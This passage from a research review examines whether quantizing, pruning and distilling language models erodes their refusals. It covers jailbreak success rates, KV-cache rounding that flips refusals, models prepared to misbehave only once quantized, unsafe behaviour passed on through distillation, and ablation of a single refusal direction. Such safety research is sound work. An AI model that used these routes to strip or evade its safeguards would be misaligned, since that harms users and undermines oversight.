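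A large model can keep refusing direct harmful requests at very low precision. Ferrara found that Qwen3.6-27B refused 98% of such requests at both 5.2 and 2.8 bits per weight. A separately produced version with 1.1 bits per weight also refused 98%, though it scored 87.7% on a knowledge test, compared with 95.2% at full precision. That version takes up about 30 billion bits, fewer than the roughly 48 billion in a 16-bit Llama-3.2-3B. Measured this way, refusing direct requests apparently needs little storage. Small models may have less spare capacity. Kaya cites work by Park, Kim and Lee (2026) in which safety failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models.

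Refusal can collapse even if a model's weights are unchanged. As a chat model writes, it keeps a record of every earlier token in the key-value cache, which operators often round to save memory. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, rounded only the cache in eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They measured the share of each original model's refusals that turned into compliance.

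| Model | Where refusal gave way | Refusals lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 bits | 90.3% by 4 bits |
| Mistral-7B | 4 bits | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1 | 2 bits | 58.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 bits | 91.8% |

Gemma-2-9B lost only 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits. Qwen2.5-7B's ability to predict text collapsed along with its refusals, but Mistral-7B's barely declined. At 2 bits, some models refused more safe prompts and also complied with more unsafe ones. Yi-9B largely lost the ability to tell the two apart. It went from refusing 2.0% of safe prompts to refusing 85.2%, and it complied with more than half of the unsafe prompts it had previously refused.

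These models kept every parameter at 16 bits, so their weights could still represent the same set of functions. In some of them, such as Gemma-2-9B, Xu and colleagues could prevent most of the damage at the most sensitive layer by rounding each part of the cache on its own scale, with the same number of bits per value. The coarser rounding had erased small values that refusal depended on. Weight quantization has a similar problem, because one large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole group.

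### Refusals held by a narrow margin

Several studies from 2026 explain these patterns by the margin of each decision. When a model begins its reply, it gives every possible next token a score. The margin of a refusal is the refusing token's lead over the complying one. Rounding changes all the scores a little, so it can flip a refusal only if its margin is narrow.

Ferrara puts this into a formula for stereotyped answers, which applies equally to refusals. If rounding to b bits adds noise of typical size σ(b) to each margin, the share of prompts on which the unwanted answer wins is

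$$R(b) = \int \rho(m)\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma(b)}\right)dm$$

where m is the margin in favour of the wanted answer, ρ describes how common each margin is, and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. Each bit removed doubles the step between levels, and so doubles σ. Suppose, for illustration, that σ is 0.5 at 4 bits.

| Bits | Size of the noise | Chance that a refusal with margin 1 flips | Chance with margin 3 |
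|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.03 | practically 0% | practically 0% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.3% | practically 0% |
| 3 | 1 | 15.9% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 2 | 30.9% | 6.7% |

This would produce a sudden drop at low precision even if capacity played no role. Refusals that are much more likely than compliance appear unchanged at 4 bits and even at 3, then begin to fail in large numbers at 2. If jailbreaks bring the likelihoods of refusing and complying closer together than plain requests do, responses to jailbreaks would also change first.

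The prediction that decisions with narrow margins change first has held up well, mostly on decisions other than refusal. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) examined models that choose among fixed options. The original version of one model gave its top option less than 70% probability on only 16% of the questions, but those questions accounted for 86% to 100% of the changed decisions, depending on the format. Decisions with wide margins can also change, as one 4-bit build changed 11 of the 18,125 decisions in which the original was at least 90% confident.

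Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) tested 50 quantized models for social bias and found that uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. Up to 21% of answers flipped between biased and unbiased while overall bias stayed the same. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports that changes also cancelled out in reward models, which score other models' replies. In one reward model, 4-bit rounding changed 3.99% of decisions but moved accuracy by only 0.03 points. Kaya cites Razan and Shivam (2026), who found that the refusals lost after quantization were those that had been weakest at full precision.

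The studies agree less on what rounding does to the margins. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) proposed that it shrinks them:

$$m' \approx c\,m + b$$

with c usually below 1 (b here is a constant, not the number of bits). Shrinking alone can't flip a decision, because a smaller lead is still a lead. The flips have to come from b, or from scatter around the line. When *Sirius-Tiamat* tested the formula on a small model that picks one option from a list, c stayed between 0.95 and 1.01. Instead, rounding shifted all the margins down, by 0.02 at 8 bits and 1.23 at 3 bits, with growing scatter.

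A common shift fits Kaya's results better than pure noise does. Noise turns some weak refusals into compliance and some weak compliance into refusal, and these changes partly cancel, as they did in the 8-bit copies. The rounding error has to push most prompts in the same direction to produce 68 changes one way and 33 the other. Random noise also predicted fewer flips than Razan and Shivam found in their test of refusals.

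Small margins between refusing and complying may explain why quantization seems to hurt the weakest models most, as it did SmolLM3-3B. A model as inconsistent as the smallest ones that Chang and colleagues trained is close to a tie on many prompts, so slight rounding would change its answers even if the new format had ample capacity. But this doesn't explain why the margins are small. Small models might lack the capacity for larger margins, or their training might never have made their refusals firm.

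### Testing the copy that ships

Kaya advises using 8 bits where memory allows and otherwise testing each build against its own original, because an operator can't tell from the bit width or the quality scores whether a particular copy still refuses. Kadadekar wants safety tests to run alongside quality tests, since a developer who tested quality first and checked safety only if something seemed wrong would have approved most of the builds that lost their refusals. For each of the 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the two measures rose together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others.

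Such a test needs a fair number of prompts. With 100 jailbreaks instead of 400, Kaya's result for Llama-3.2-3B would have been a split of about 13 to 3, which just passes the usual threshold for significance. The smaller shift in Qwen2.5-3B would have been roughly 12 to 6, which a tester would have attributed to chance.

Researchers have looked for checks that take less work. Kadadekar noticed that builds that lose refusals also stop opening their remaining refusals with the same stock phrases. A score based on this change flagged all ten builds that had lost refusals while keeping their quality, and rated 23 of the 45 compressed builds as low risk. However, Kadadekar had tuned the score on those same builds. Four measurements of the models' internal states did not reliably identify the dangerous builds. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) proposes another internal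 measurement, taken just before the model starts its reply. It is meant to distinguish a copy that no longer recognises a harmful request from one that recognises it and complies anyway.

Regulation does not yet account for the difference between a model and its builds. Ferrara points out that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly rely on evaluations, and asks that every evaluation state the precision and configuration it covers. Ferrara also wants tests of open-ended answers, because the compressed Qwen3.6-27B passed the refusal tests but included unprompted stereotypes in about a quarter of its open-ended answers. That rate was nearly the same at every level of compression when scored by an independent judge, so the finding is more relevant to the choice of tests than to the effects of rounding.

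A developer who tests every official build still covers only some of the versions people run. Third parties make many of the 4-bit copies, often with a single command, and a malicious third party can prepare a model that behaves well until someone quantizes it. The serving software can also change a model's behaviour. When Xu and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B in vLLM, a widely used serving program, one of its standard 8-bit cache settings turned 30.3% of the model's refusals into compliance, and another turned 7.1%. The weights were the same throughout, so testing the model file alone would have missed the difference.

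## Pruned language models

Pruning removes weights, so it tests the need for capacity more directly than rounding them does. If refusal needs more capacity than ordinary tasks, pruning should weaken refusal faster than other abilities. If everything declines together, general damage is the more likely cause.

Most of the studies use a method called Wanda, which scores each weight by its size times the typical size of the input it multiplies, then sets the lowest-scoring weights to zero. A weight of −0.12 that usually receives an input of 5 scores 0.60, so it ranks above a weight of 0.19 that usually receives an input of 1, which scores 0.19. Researchers estimate the input sizes from calibration data and usually don't retrain the model afterwards.

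### Up to 30% of the weights

Light pruning can make a model refuse more jailbreaks. Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, put 225 harmful tasks into ten jailbreak templates and tested three 7-billion-parameter models. When they removed 20% of the weights in the attention layers of Llama 2 Chat, its refusal rate rose by an average of 8.5%. Vicuna 1.3 improved less and Mistral hardly changed. At 30%, Llama 2 refused less often than the unpruned model. Attention layers hold only about a third of Llama 2's weights, so the best version had lost about 6% of its weights. *Compressed but Compromised?*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, reports a similar pattern, with more resistance to jailbreaks after 10% to 30% pruning and less at higher rates.

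The gain depends on the test. When Hasan and colleagues put requests from another public collection into the same templates, Llama 2 refused 5,699 of 5,720 prompts before pruning and 5,706 after 20% pruning. They tried the GCG attack on only ten requests per version. It succeeded four times against the original model, never against the 30% pruned version and four times against the 40% pruned version. They report p = 0.03 for the 30% version, but a two-sided exact test gives 0.09, and this was one of four comparisons.

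Hasan and colleagues attribute the gain to sharper attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on earlier tokens. In the pruned Llama 2, tokens in the harmful request drew more on one another and less on the template around them. This effect and the refusals both peaked at 20% pruning. But pruning attention layers is bound to change attention somehow, and a shared peak among four pruning levels is weak evidence that one causes the other.

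Several results count against the alternative explanation that pruning made the model worse at following the attack, like the small models in Wang and colleagues' tests that lost track of long jailbreaks. At 20% pruning, Llama 2's score on a broad knowledge test fell only from 48.3% to 47.5%, and the model found facts in long documents about as well as before. Hasan and colleagues also counted irrelevant or inadequate replies as successful jailbreaks, so confused replies could not have raised the refusal rate. In one example, the pruned model still answered as the character assigned in the template, but refused the request.

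Another finding by Hasan and colleagues fits both explanations. The pruned model predicted jailbreak templates less well than the original did, even for requests that both models predicted equally well. They think it had become more sensitive to artificial text, but it may have processed the templates less well. Testing it on harmless tasks in the same templates would help to settle this, because it should still do them if it attends more closely to the request, but not if it has trouble following the prompt.

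Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, conclude that even light pruning severely weakens refusal. They removed the smallest 10% or 20% of the weights from six models and tested each model on 100 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. They report how many refusals each model lost and how many verdicts changed in either direction. Subtracting the first number from the second gives the number of refusals gained. The table shows the results for 20% pruning.

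| Model | Refusals lost | Refusals gained | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14 | 10 | −4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 2 | −5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 7 | +3 |
| Mistral-7B | 7 | 5 | −2 |

The gains and losses nearly cancel, much like the verdict changes in Kaya's 8-bit copies. The verdicts are also unreliable, because the program that assigned them counted any reply containing a word such as "illegal" or "harmful" as a refusal, even if the reply gave a warning and then helped. Li and colleagues cut off replies after 64 tokens and did not measure general ability, so their study cannot show whether refusal falls faster than general ability.

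Which weights are removed can matter as much as how many. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) describes a method that spares parts of the network linked to refusal. At a pruning ratio of 30%, it produced refusal rates up to 50% higher than ordinary pruning with the same computation. However, the method first checks whether a prompt looks adversarial, and that check may account for part of the gain. Pruning aimed at harmful behaviour can also raise refusal above the original model's level. In one test in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), the refusal rate rose from 55.7% to 93.2%.

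### Half the weights

Pruning 50% of a model's weights clearly reduces its general ability, so that loss can be compared with any loss of refusal. *UniComp* measured how much of the original model's score each pruned model kept. It used the pruning method Wanda in two ways, removing either any half of the weights or exactly two in every group of four. Chips can skip the removed weights more easily in the second pattern, but Wanda has less choice about which weights to remove.

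| Model | Pattern | Safety kept | Knowledge kept | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | any half | 101% | 84% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | two in every four | 96% | 61% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | any half | 77% | 90% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | two in every four | 89% | 83% | 51% |

After pruning, Llama kept nearly all of its safety score while its reasoning collapsed, the opposite of what we would expect if safety needed more capacity. Qwen did lose more safety than knowledge when pruning could remove any half of its weights. But a stricter pattern for choosing which weights to remove damaged Qwen's abilities further and left it with a higher safety score. Across 17 combinations of model and compression method, the safety and ability that models retained were almost uncorrelated (rank correlation −0.04).

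The safety score combines resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of harmful requests and willingness to answer harmless ones. A model that refuses less can therefore lose points for answering harmful requests and regain them for answering harmless ones. A model too damaged to follow a jailbreak may also score well.

In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Chhabra and Khalili removed half the weights of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B and tested each model on 100 harmful requests, with and without an added attack string. When they pruned with Wanda, using ordinary instructions as calibration data, the attack success rate for Llama-2-7B barely changed on plain requests, from 16% to 17%, but rose from 9% to 24% with the attack string. For Llama-3-8B, it rose from 1% to 4% on plain requests and from 1% to 13% with the attack string.

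Resistance to attacks declined more than refusal of plain requests, which is consistent with a need for extra capacity. But a shortage of weights doesn't explain most of the loss. When Chhabra and Khalili used refused harmful requests as the calibration data, attack success with the added string was only 13% for Llama-2-7B and 4% for Llama-3-8B, even though both pruned versions of each model kept the same number of weights. The calibration requests came from the same collection as the test requests, so this version may have done better than it would on new ones. The plain and attacked prompts also differed in format, because only the attacked ones had the usual chat message markers.

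Removing the smallest weights instead raised the attack success rate on plain requests to Llama-2-7B from 16% to 60%. This model also did worse than the Wanda versions on general tests, scoring 48% on one test of common sense compared with their 55% or so. Chhabra and Khalili searched the replies for refusal phrases, so they would have counted a garbled reply as a successful attack. The 60% may therefore include many useless replies.

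In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-v1.6-13B, a model that answers questions about images, on 420 harmful inputs, some of which had the harmful part in the image. A judge model sorted the replies into three categories: coherent refusals, incoherent text and coherent harmful answers. The last column excludes the incoherent replies.

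| Version | Genuine refusal | Incoherent | Complied | Refusals among coherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% | 39% |
| 10% pruned | 37.0% | 1.4% | 61.6% | 38% |
| 20% pruned | 35.6% | 2.1% | 62.3% | 36% |
| 30% pruned | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% | 33% |
| 50% pruned | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% | 28% |
| 4-bit weights | 33.9% | 1.9% | 64.2% | 35% |

Elluru and colleagues describe a sharp transition between 30% and 50% pruning, but most of it is a loss of coherence. Among coherent replies, the share of refusals falls by about two points for every 10% of the weights removed up to 30%, and only slightly faster after that. Counting only harmful answers would make the 50% version look safest, because it complied least. Light pruning did not increase refusals in this model as it did in Llama 2, although this model refused only 39% of harmful inputs before pruning.

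The 50% version kept 56% of the original model's genuine refusals, and the 4-bit version kept 87%. On ordinary questions about images, a smaller LLaVA model kept about 88% of its accuracy after 50% pruning and about 95% at 4 bits. Refusal seems to fall faster than ability, but the comparison is poor because, in the accuracy tests, Elluru and colleagues compressed only the parts that process the image and pass it to the language model. A model that answers incoherently 22% of the time has probably lost far more than 12% of its ability.

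The 4-bit version also has more capacity than the 50% version, but only about 6% more by Frantar and colleagues' measure, which seems too little to explain the gap in refusals.

Elluru and colleagues also looked for the components behind refusal by copying each component's activity from a matched harmless input and measuring how much the model's leaning towards refusal changed. When they pruned half the weights in the 30 components with the largest effects, the rate of genuine refusals was 32.5%. Doing the same to 30 randomly chosen components gave an average of 32.6% over ten selections. In this model, refusal does not seem to depend on a small group of components that pruning might happen to hit. This is hard to reconcile with the benefit that *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* reports from sparing refusal-related parts, unless much of that benefit came from detecting adversarial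 prompts.

### Whole layers

Depth pruning deletes entire layers, also called blocks, from a model. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) applied it to four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. They removed the blocks that changed their input least, choosing the number for each model so that its abilities were damaged but still measurable. The models refused between 66 and 97 of 100 unsafe prompts before pruning, and between 29 and 51 afterwards.

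Other abilities fell further. The table shows how much of each score remained, after subtracting what a model could get by guessing. For refusal, the score is the refusal gap, which is the refusal rate on unsafe prompts minus the rate on safe ones. Function calling means writing a correct instruction for another program.

| Model | Blocks removed | Function calling | Maths | Following instructions | Knowledge | Refusal gap |
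|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 of 16 | 0% | 7% | 43% | −5% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7 of 28 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 24% | 37% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4 of 24 | 5% | 6% | 33% | 68% | 29% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 2 of 16 | 4% | 2% | 66% | 9% | 64% |

Pruning damaged refusal much less than maths and function calling in every model, and about as much as instruction following on average. Only SmolLM2 kept clearly more of its knowledge than of its refusal gap. The knowledge figures for Llama and OLMo mean little, because both models scored only slightly above chance before pruning.

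Refusals may have fallen partly because pruning made the models less coherent. Dhoka and colleagues searched for refusal phrases in the first 300 characters of each reply, a method that agreed with a human labeller on 92% of 240 replies. They did not judge whether the other replies were harmful. After pruning, Llama produced readable JSON, a common data format, for only 10% of the prompts that asked for it, so some of its replies to unsafe prompts were probably useless too.

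Brief retraining restored refusal faster than maths. Dhoka and colleagues trained the pruned models on 1 million tokens, divided equally among six kinds of prompt, with replies written by the unpruned version of each model. The safety score, an average of refusal on unsafe prompts and compliance on safe ones, returned to between 96% and 104% of its original value. Maths recovered to only 15% to 38%, and to 29% to 58% after 4.48 million tokens. The pruned models could evidently still learn to refuse about as well as the originals, so a lack of capacity didn't cause the loss. But the test contained no jailbreaks, and the retraining data included harmful prompts, so the result is weak evidence about robust refusal.

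A pruned model can also recover its safety score while behaving very differently from the original. The original Qwen refused 97% of unsafe prompts but also 51% of safe ones. After retraining on the equal mixture, the pruned model again refused more than half of safe prompts (59%, or 52% with the longer training). Retraining on a mixture with no safety examples produced a model that refused 6% of safe prompts and only 50% of unsafe ones. Its safety score was still 99% of the original's, because it gained nearly as much from answering more safe prompts as it lost from answering more unsafe ones.

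## Distilled language models

"Distillation" can mean building a small student model from a large one, as Meta did for Llama-3.2-3B, or training a finished small model further on a teacher model's answers. The second procedure doesn't change the number of weights, so if the student complies with more harmful requests afterwards, lost capacity can't be the reason.

Capacity could still matter if the student is too small to learn the teacher's skills and keep its refusals. But if another training method teaches those skills to a student of the same size without weakening its refusals, then a model of that size has enough capacity for both.

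### Training on harmless answers

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained three small chat models on about 15,000 harmless instructions with written answers. Each model had a teacher from the same model family, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Half of the training signal came from the written answers and half from the teacher's probabilities for each next token.

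Some students trained on text in the chat format, which uses special markers to show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Others trained on the same text without the markers, but the main tests always used them. The table shows the attack success rate on two collections of harmful requests. The last column shows results for a student that learned from the written answers alone.

| Student | Test | Before | Plain text | Chat format | Chat format, no teacher |
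|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 31.9% |

On two other tests, distillation raised the rate by about eight points at most.

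All three models became less safe in the chat format, even though they kept the same number of weights. For Qwen, and for Gemma on SORRY-Bench, training on the written answers alone reduced safety as much as training with a teacher. The Llama and Gemma students did clearly worse with a teacher than without one, but only on HarmBench.

The plain-text students stayed safer but learned less. Their answers overlapped less with the reference answers, with Llama scoring 24.8, compared with 29.0 in the chat format and 19.8 for the untrained model. When Budathoki and colleagues put half of the examples in each format, Llama scored 28.6, and its HarmBench rate was 23.1%, compared with 39.8% in the chat format alone. A student of the same size could therefore learn almost as much while losing much less safety, so limited capacity probably doesn't explain Llama's trade-off. The same mixture helped Gemma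 less, leaving its SORRY-Bench rate at 38.9%.

Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format causes most of the harm, but their own control casts doubt on this. Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate was 51.4% when both the student and the teacher used the chat format, compared with 18.3% when only the student did and 16.9% when only the teacher did. If the teacher uses a different format from the student, its probabilities may keep the student from changing much.

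Plain-text training also looks safer than it is, because the main tests used the chat format. When tested without chat markers, the plain-text Gemma student complied with 41.0% of SORRY-Bench's unsafe requests, up from 19.9% before training. The plain-text Qwen student complied more often on this test than the chat-format one (57.7% against 54.1%).

Chat-format training halved the separation between Gemma's internal activity on harmful and on harmless prompts, while plain-text training barely changed it. In Llama, chat-format training reduced the separation by only about a tenth, even though Llama's HarmBench rate more than tripled.

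### Copying refusals in ten languages

Training on harmless answers might erode refusal simply because those answers contain no refusals. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues instead trained students on a teacher's refusals. They sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini, then fine-tuned three chat models on its replies. They tested the students on 3,150 harmful prompts from another collection, which also covers ten languages, and used GPT-4o as the judge. The teacher gave unsafe replies to 3.1% of the test prompts.

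Every student's jailbreak rate rose, by up to 16.6 points. The table also shows the students' scores on the school maths problems in GSM8K and the results when Zhang and colleagues kept only the simple refusals.

| Student | Measure | Before | All replies | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Jailbreaks | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | Maths | 70.4% | 62.6% | 61.5% |
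| Gemma-2-2B | Jailbreaks | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Maths | 60.6% | 53.0% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Jailbreaks | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Maths | 92.1% | 87.5% | 87.7% |

Over repeated training runs, Gemma averaged 19.7% and Qwen 8.6%, both clearly above their starting points. Llama's small increase was not significant. Zhang and colleagues trained the students with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. But Gemma did about as badly (19.8%) when they trained all its weights.

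Much of the trouble came from "boundary" replies, which stay safe but engage with the prompt, for example by playing along with a risky role-play up to a point or by discussing a sensitive piece of history. A language model judge classified 33.1% of o1-mini's replies as boundary replies and 57.2% as simple refusals. A student that copies a boundary reply may learn to engage with harmful prompts without learning where the teacher would stop.

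Llama and Qwen were safer after training on simple refusals alone than before any distillation. Eight billion parameters were therefore enough for both models to resist more of the harmful prompts, and the loss of safety in the main experiment came from the choice of training examples. The smaller training set doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because both models lost about as much maths ability as in the main experiment. However, short refusals might also teach a student model to refuse harmless questions, which a test containing only harmful prompts can't detect.

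Gemma, the smallest student, stayed seven points less safe than the original model even when trained on the simple refusals. It may have had too little capacity to learn them, or this kind of training may make Gemma models less safe in general, since the much larger Gemma-3-12B also lost 6.8 points of safety when trained on all the replies.

The loss in maths is similarly ambiguous. All three students lost between about 4.5 and 8 points in the main experiment, which could mean that refusals and maths compete for capacity. But the 8-billion-parameter Llama lost slightly more than the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to forgetting caused by the narrow training data.

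Some of the new unsafe replies come from better language skills. Before training, Qwen looked safe in Swahili partly because it gave irrelevant or unintelligible replies to 87% of the Swahili prompts. Although Swahili was not among the training languages, the share of such replies fell by about ten percentage points after training, and the share of unsafe replies rose by a similar amount.

These students saw only the teacher's text, because OpenAI doesn't reveal o1-mini's token probabilities. *To Distill or Not to Distill*, an anonymous 2025 conference submission cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that distilling from either text or probabilities made students less safe. Distilling from probabilities did about 50% more damage, even though they contain more information about how firmly the teacher refuses. Budathoki and colleagues' results support this only partly, since adding the teacher's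 probabilities hurt Llama a good deal on HarmBench but made almost no difference to Qwen.

### What students pick up from unsafe teachers

A student can also become unsafe by imitating an unsafe teacher. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), students learned from filtered records of a teacher agent that had an unsafe habit. The students' unsafe behaviour rose by 34.3 percentage points in one setting. In another setting, where the agent's commands were actually run, unsafe behaviour was 20.0 points higher than in a control group trained on records of the same format. The effect varied a lot between training runs.

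The student's general ability hardly changed. It scored 65.7% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 68.4% for the baseline, and 73.2% on GSM8K, a maths test, compared with 70.4%. The student became unsafe while getting slightly better at maths, so a shortage of capacity seems an unlikely explanation.

*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) applies the idea to refusal. It weakens a teacher's refusals by altering its internal activity as it runs, then trains students on harmless material from that teacher. The students still inherit the weakened refusals. Checking the training data for harmful content would not catch this, so the paper recommends testing the finished student with adversarial prompts, especially when teacher and student share a base model.

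Ordinary teachers have flaws too. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that students copy a teacher's errors disproportionately, and that this effect grows as training relies more on the teacher. Zhang and colleagues suspect that something similar magnified o1-mini's few failures. That is hard to reconcile with their own results for Llama and Qwen, which had the same teacher but ended up safer than before once the boundary replies were removed.

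### Students built smaller than their teachers

When a developer builds a new, smaller student model, both the size and the training change. The law of robustness limits how robust the student can be, however good its teacher is, but other factors may keep its robustness well below that limit.

*UniComp* tested three students of this kind alongside pruned and quantized versions of the same original models. NVIDIA made two 4-billion-parameter Minitron models from Llama-3.1-8B, one by removing layers and the other by making the layers narrower, and then distilled the original into each smaller model. The third, Low-Rank Clone, is a 4-billion-parameter student of Qwen2.5-7B that was pruned gradually during distillation. For the pruned versions in the table, SparseGPT set half the weights to zero and adjusted the rest to compensate.

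| Version | Malicious requests refused | Overall safety kept | Knowledge kept | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 87.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4-bit, AWQ | 87.1% | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | 88.7% | 84% | 100% | 81% |
| Half pruned | 80.1% | 101% | 86% | 48% |
| Minitron, fewer layers | 36.0% | 86% | 92% | 47% |
| Minitron, narrower layers | 35.6% | 84% | 95% | 61% |
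| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 91.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4-bit, AWQ | 89.4% | 93% | 99% | 95% |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | 87.9% | 87% | 99% | 99% |
| Half pruned | 81.9% | 78% | 93% | 76% |
| Low-Rank Clone | 81.2% | 72% | 92% | 57% |

The Minitron students kept nearly all of their teacher's knowledge but refused fewer than half as many malicious requests. This doesn't by itself show that refusal needs more capacity than knowledge, because the pruned Llama, which also had about half of the original's weights left, still refused 80%, and Low-Rank Clone refused 81% with 4 billion parameters.

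The training data is a more likely cause. *UniComp* estimates that the Minitron distillation used about 94 billion tokens of text but doesn't report whether the students had any safety training, so they may have had few refusals to copy. Dhoka and colleagues retrained pruned models on data that was one-sixth safety prompts, and those models did recover their refusals.

The students of the two teachers also changed in different ways. The Minitron models scored higher than the original Llama at answering harmless questions that sound harmful (66.5 and 63.0, compared with 57.0), so part of their change is that they answer more requests of every kind. Low-Rank Clone refused fewer malicious requests, and its score on the harmless questions fell from 54.0 to 46.5, which suggests it became worse at distinguishing the two.

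The overall safety scores are less trustworthy than the refusal rates because they include a seriously flawed jailbreak test. The automated judge agreed with a human on only 8 of the 13 jailbreak replies checked, and 14 of the 19 jailbreak scores match another model's to two decimal places. For instance, both originals score 86.97, and Low-Rank Clone and two pruned versions of Qwen all score 35.00. So many exact matches among different models are unlikely to be real measurements. They also cast doubt on the overall scores of pruned models, including the apparent finding that Qwen lost more safety than knowledge when pruning removed any half of its weights.

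Distillation into a new network can also make a safety measure stronger. Developers sometimes use unlearning, which is further training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, but a few steps of fine-tuning can bring the knowledge back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trained a randomly initialized student on the outputs of a model that had undergone unlearning. The student picked up the model's visible behaviour but not its hidden abilities. Refusal differs from unlearning, since a model can refuse to use knowledge it still has, but the result shows a student doesn't have to inherit its teacher's weaknesses.

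### One teacher and students of several sizes

Isolating the effect of size would require comparing several students with the same teacher, data and training but different numbers of parameters. None of these studies makes that comparison. Budathoki and colleagues vary the format, Zhang and colleagues vary the replies, and *Imprinting* (2026) varies the teacher, pairing each student with an ordinary and a harm-accepting version of the same 32-billion-parameter model. *UniComp* compares models of many sizes, but only after pruning and quantization, and only on ability.

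Zhang and colleagues come closest, because they repeated their main experiment on three larger models.

| Family | Smaller student | Change in jailbreak rate | Larger student | Change in jailbreak rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen3-8B | +2.6 points | Qwen3-14B | +0.9 points |
| Gemma | Gemma-2-2B | +16.6 points | Gemma-3-12B | +6.8 points |
| Llama | Llama-3-8B | +1.4 points | Llama-2-13B | +8.4 points |

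The larger student lost less safety in two families and more in the third. Only the two Qwen models are from the same generation, and they are fairly similar in size, with safety losses that differ by less than two points. Zhang and colleagues think model family matters more than size, which fits the poor results of both Gemma models.

DeepSeek's small reasoning models cover a wider range of sizes. DeepSeek made them all by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers, which again left their sizes unchanged. In tests by Wu, Li and colleagues, the 32-billion-parameter version complied with direct harmful requests slightly more often than the 1.5-billion-parameter one. If limited capacity kept these models from refusing, the larger one should have refused much more often.

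But most of these students started as base models with no safety training. Their high compliance may therefore mean that they never learned to refuse, rather than that distillation removed their refusals. The starting models also differed, because DeepSeek used maths-specialised versions for the smallest Qwen students and general versions for the larger ones. Some researchers now try to teach safety along with reasoning by training students on both a model's refusals and its explanations for them. Zhang and colleagues' students saw only the final replies, which may be one reason they failed to learn the rule behind them.

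*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) could, with a few design changes, separate the effect of model size from other factors. Its teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, learned about safety from the start of its training instead of at the end, and is no larger than any of its students, which have 1.7, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The two larger students, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3-8B, receive the same safety prompts and the same method of distillation, but the 3B model is itself distilled, so they differ in training history as well as size. The smallest student comes from another family and needs a different distillation method because its tokenizer differs from that of the Llama models. The models that Magnusson and colleagues trained would make better students, since they differ mainly in size and in the amount of training text.

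## Where refusal sits in the weights, and whether it can be restored at the same size

If refusal took up a large part of a network's capacity, a small or compressed model might have no room for it. Refusal rates alone can't show how much capacity it takes up, so some researchers have deleted weights or altered internal activity in chat models to find out what refusal depends on.

### How much of a network refusal uses

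In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) took the difference between chat models' average activations on harmful and harmless requests, which gives one direction in the space of activations. When they removed that direction, models that normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests started to comply, and when they added it, the models refused harmless requests. OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, has activations with 2,048 dimensions, so one direction is a tiny share of the space.

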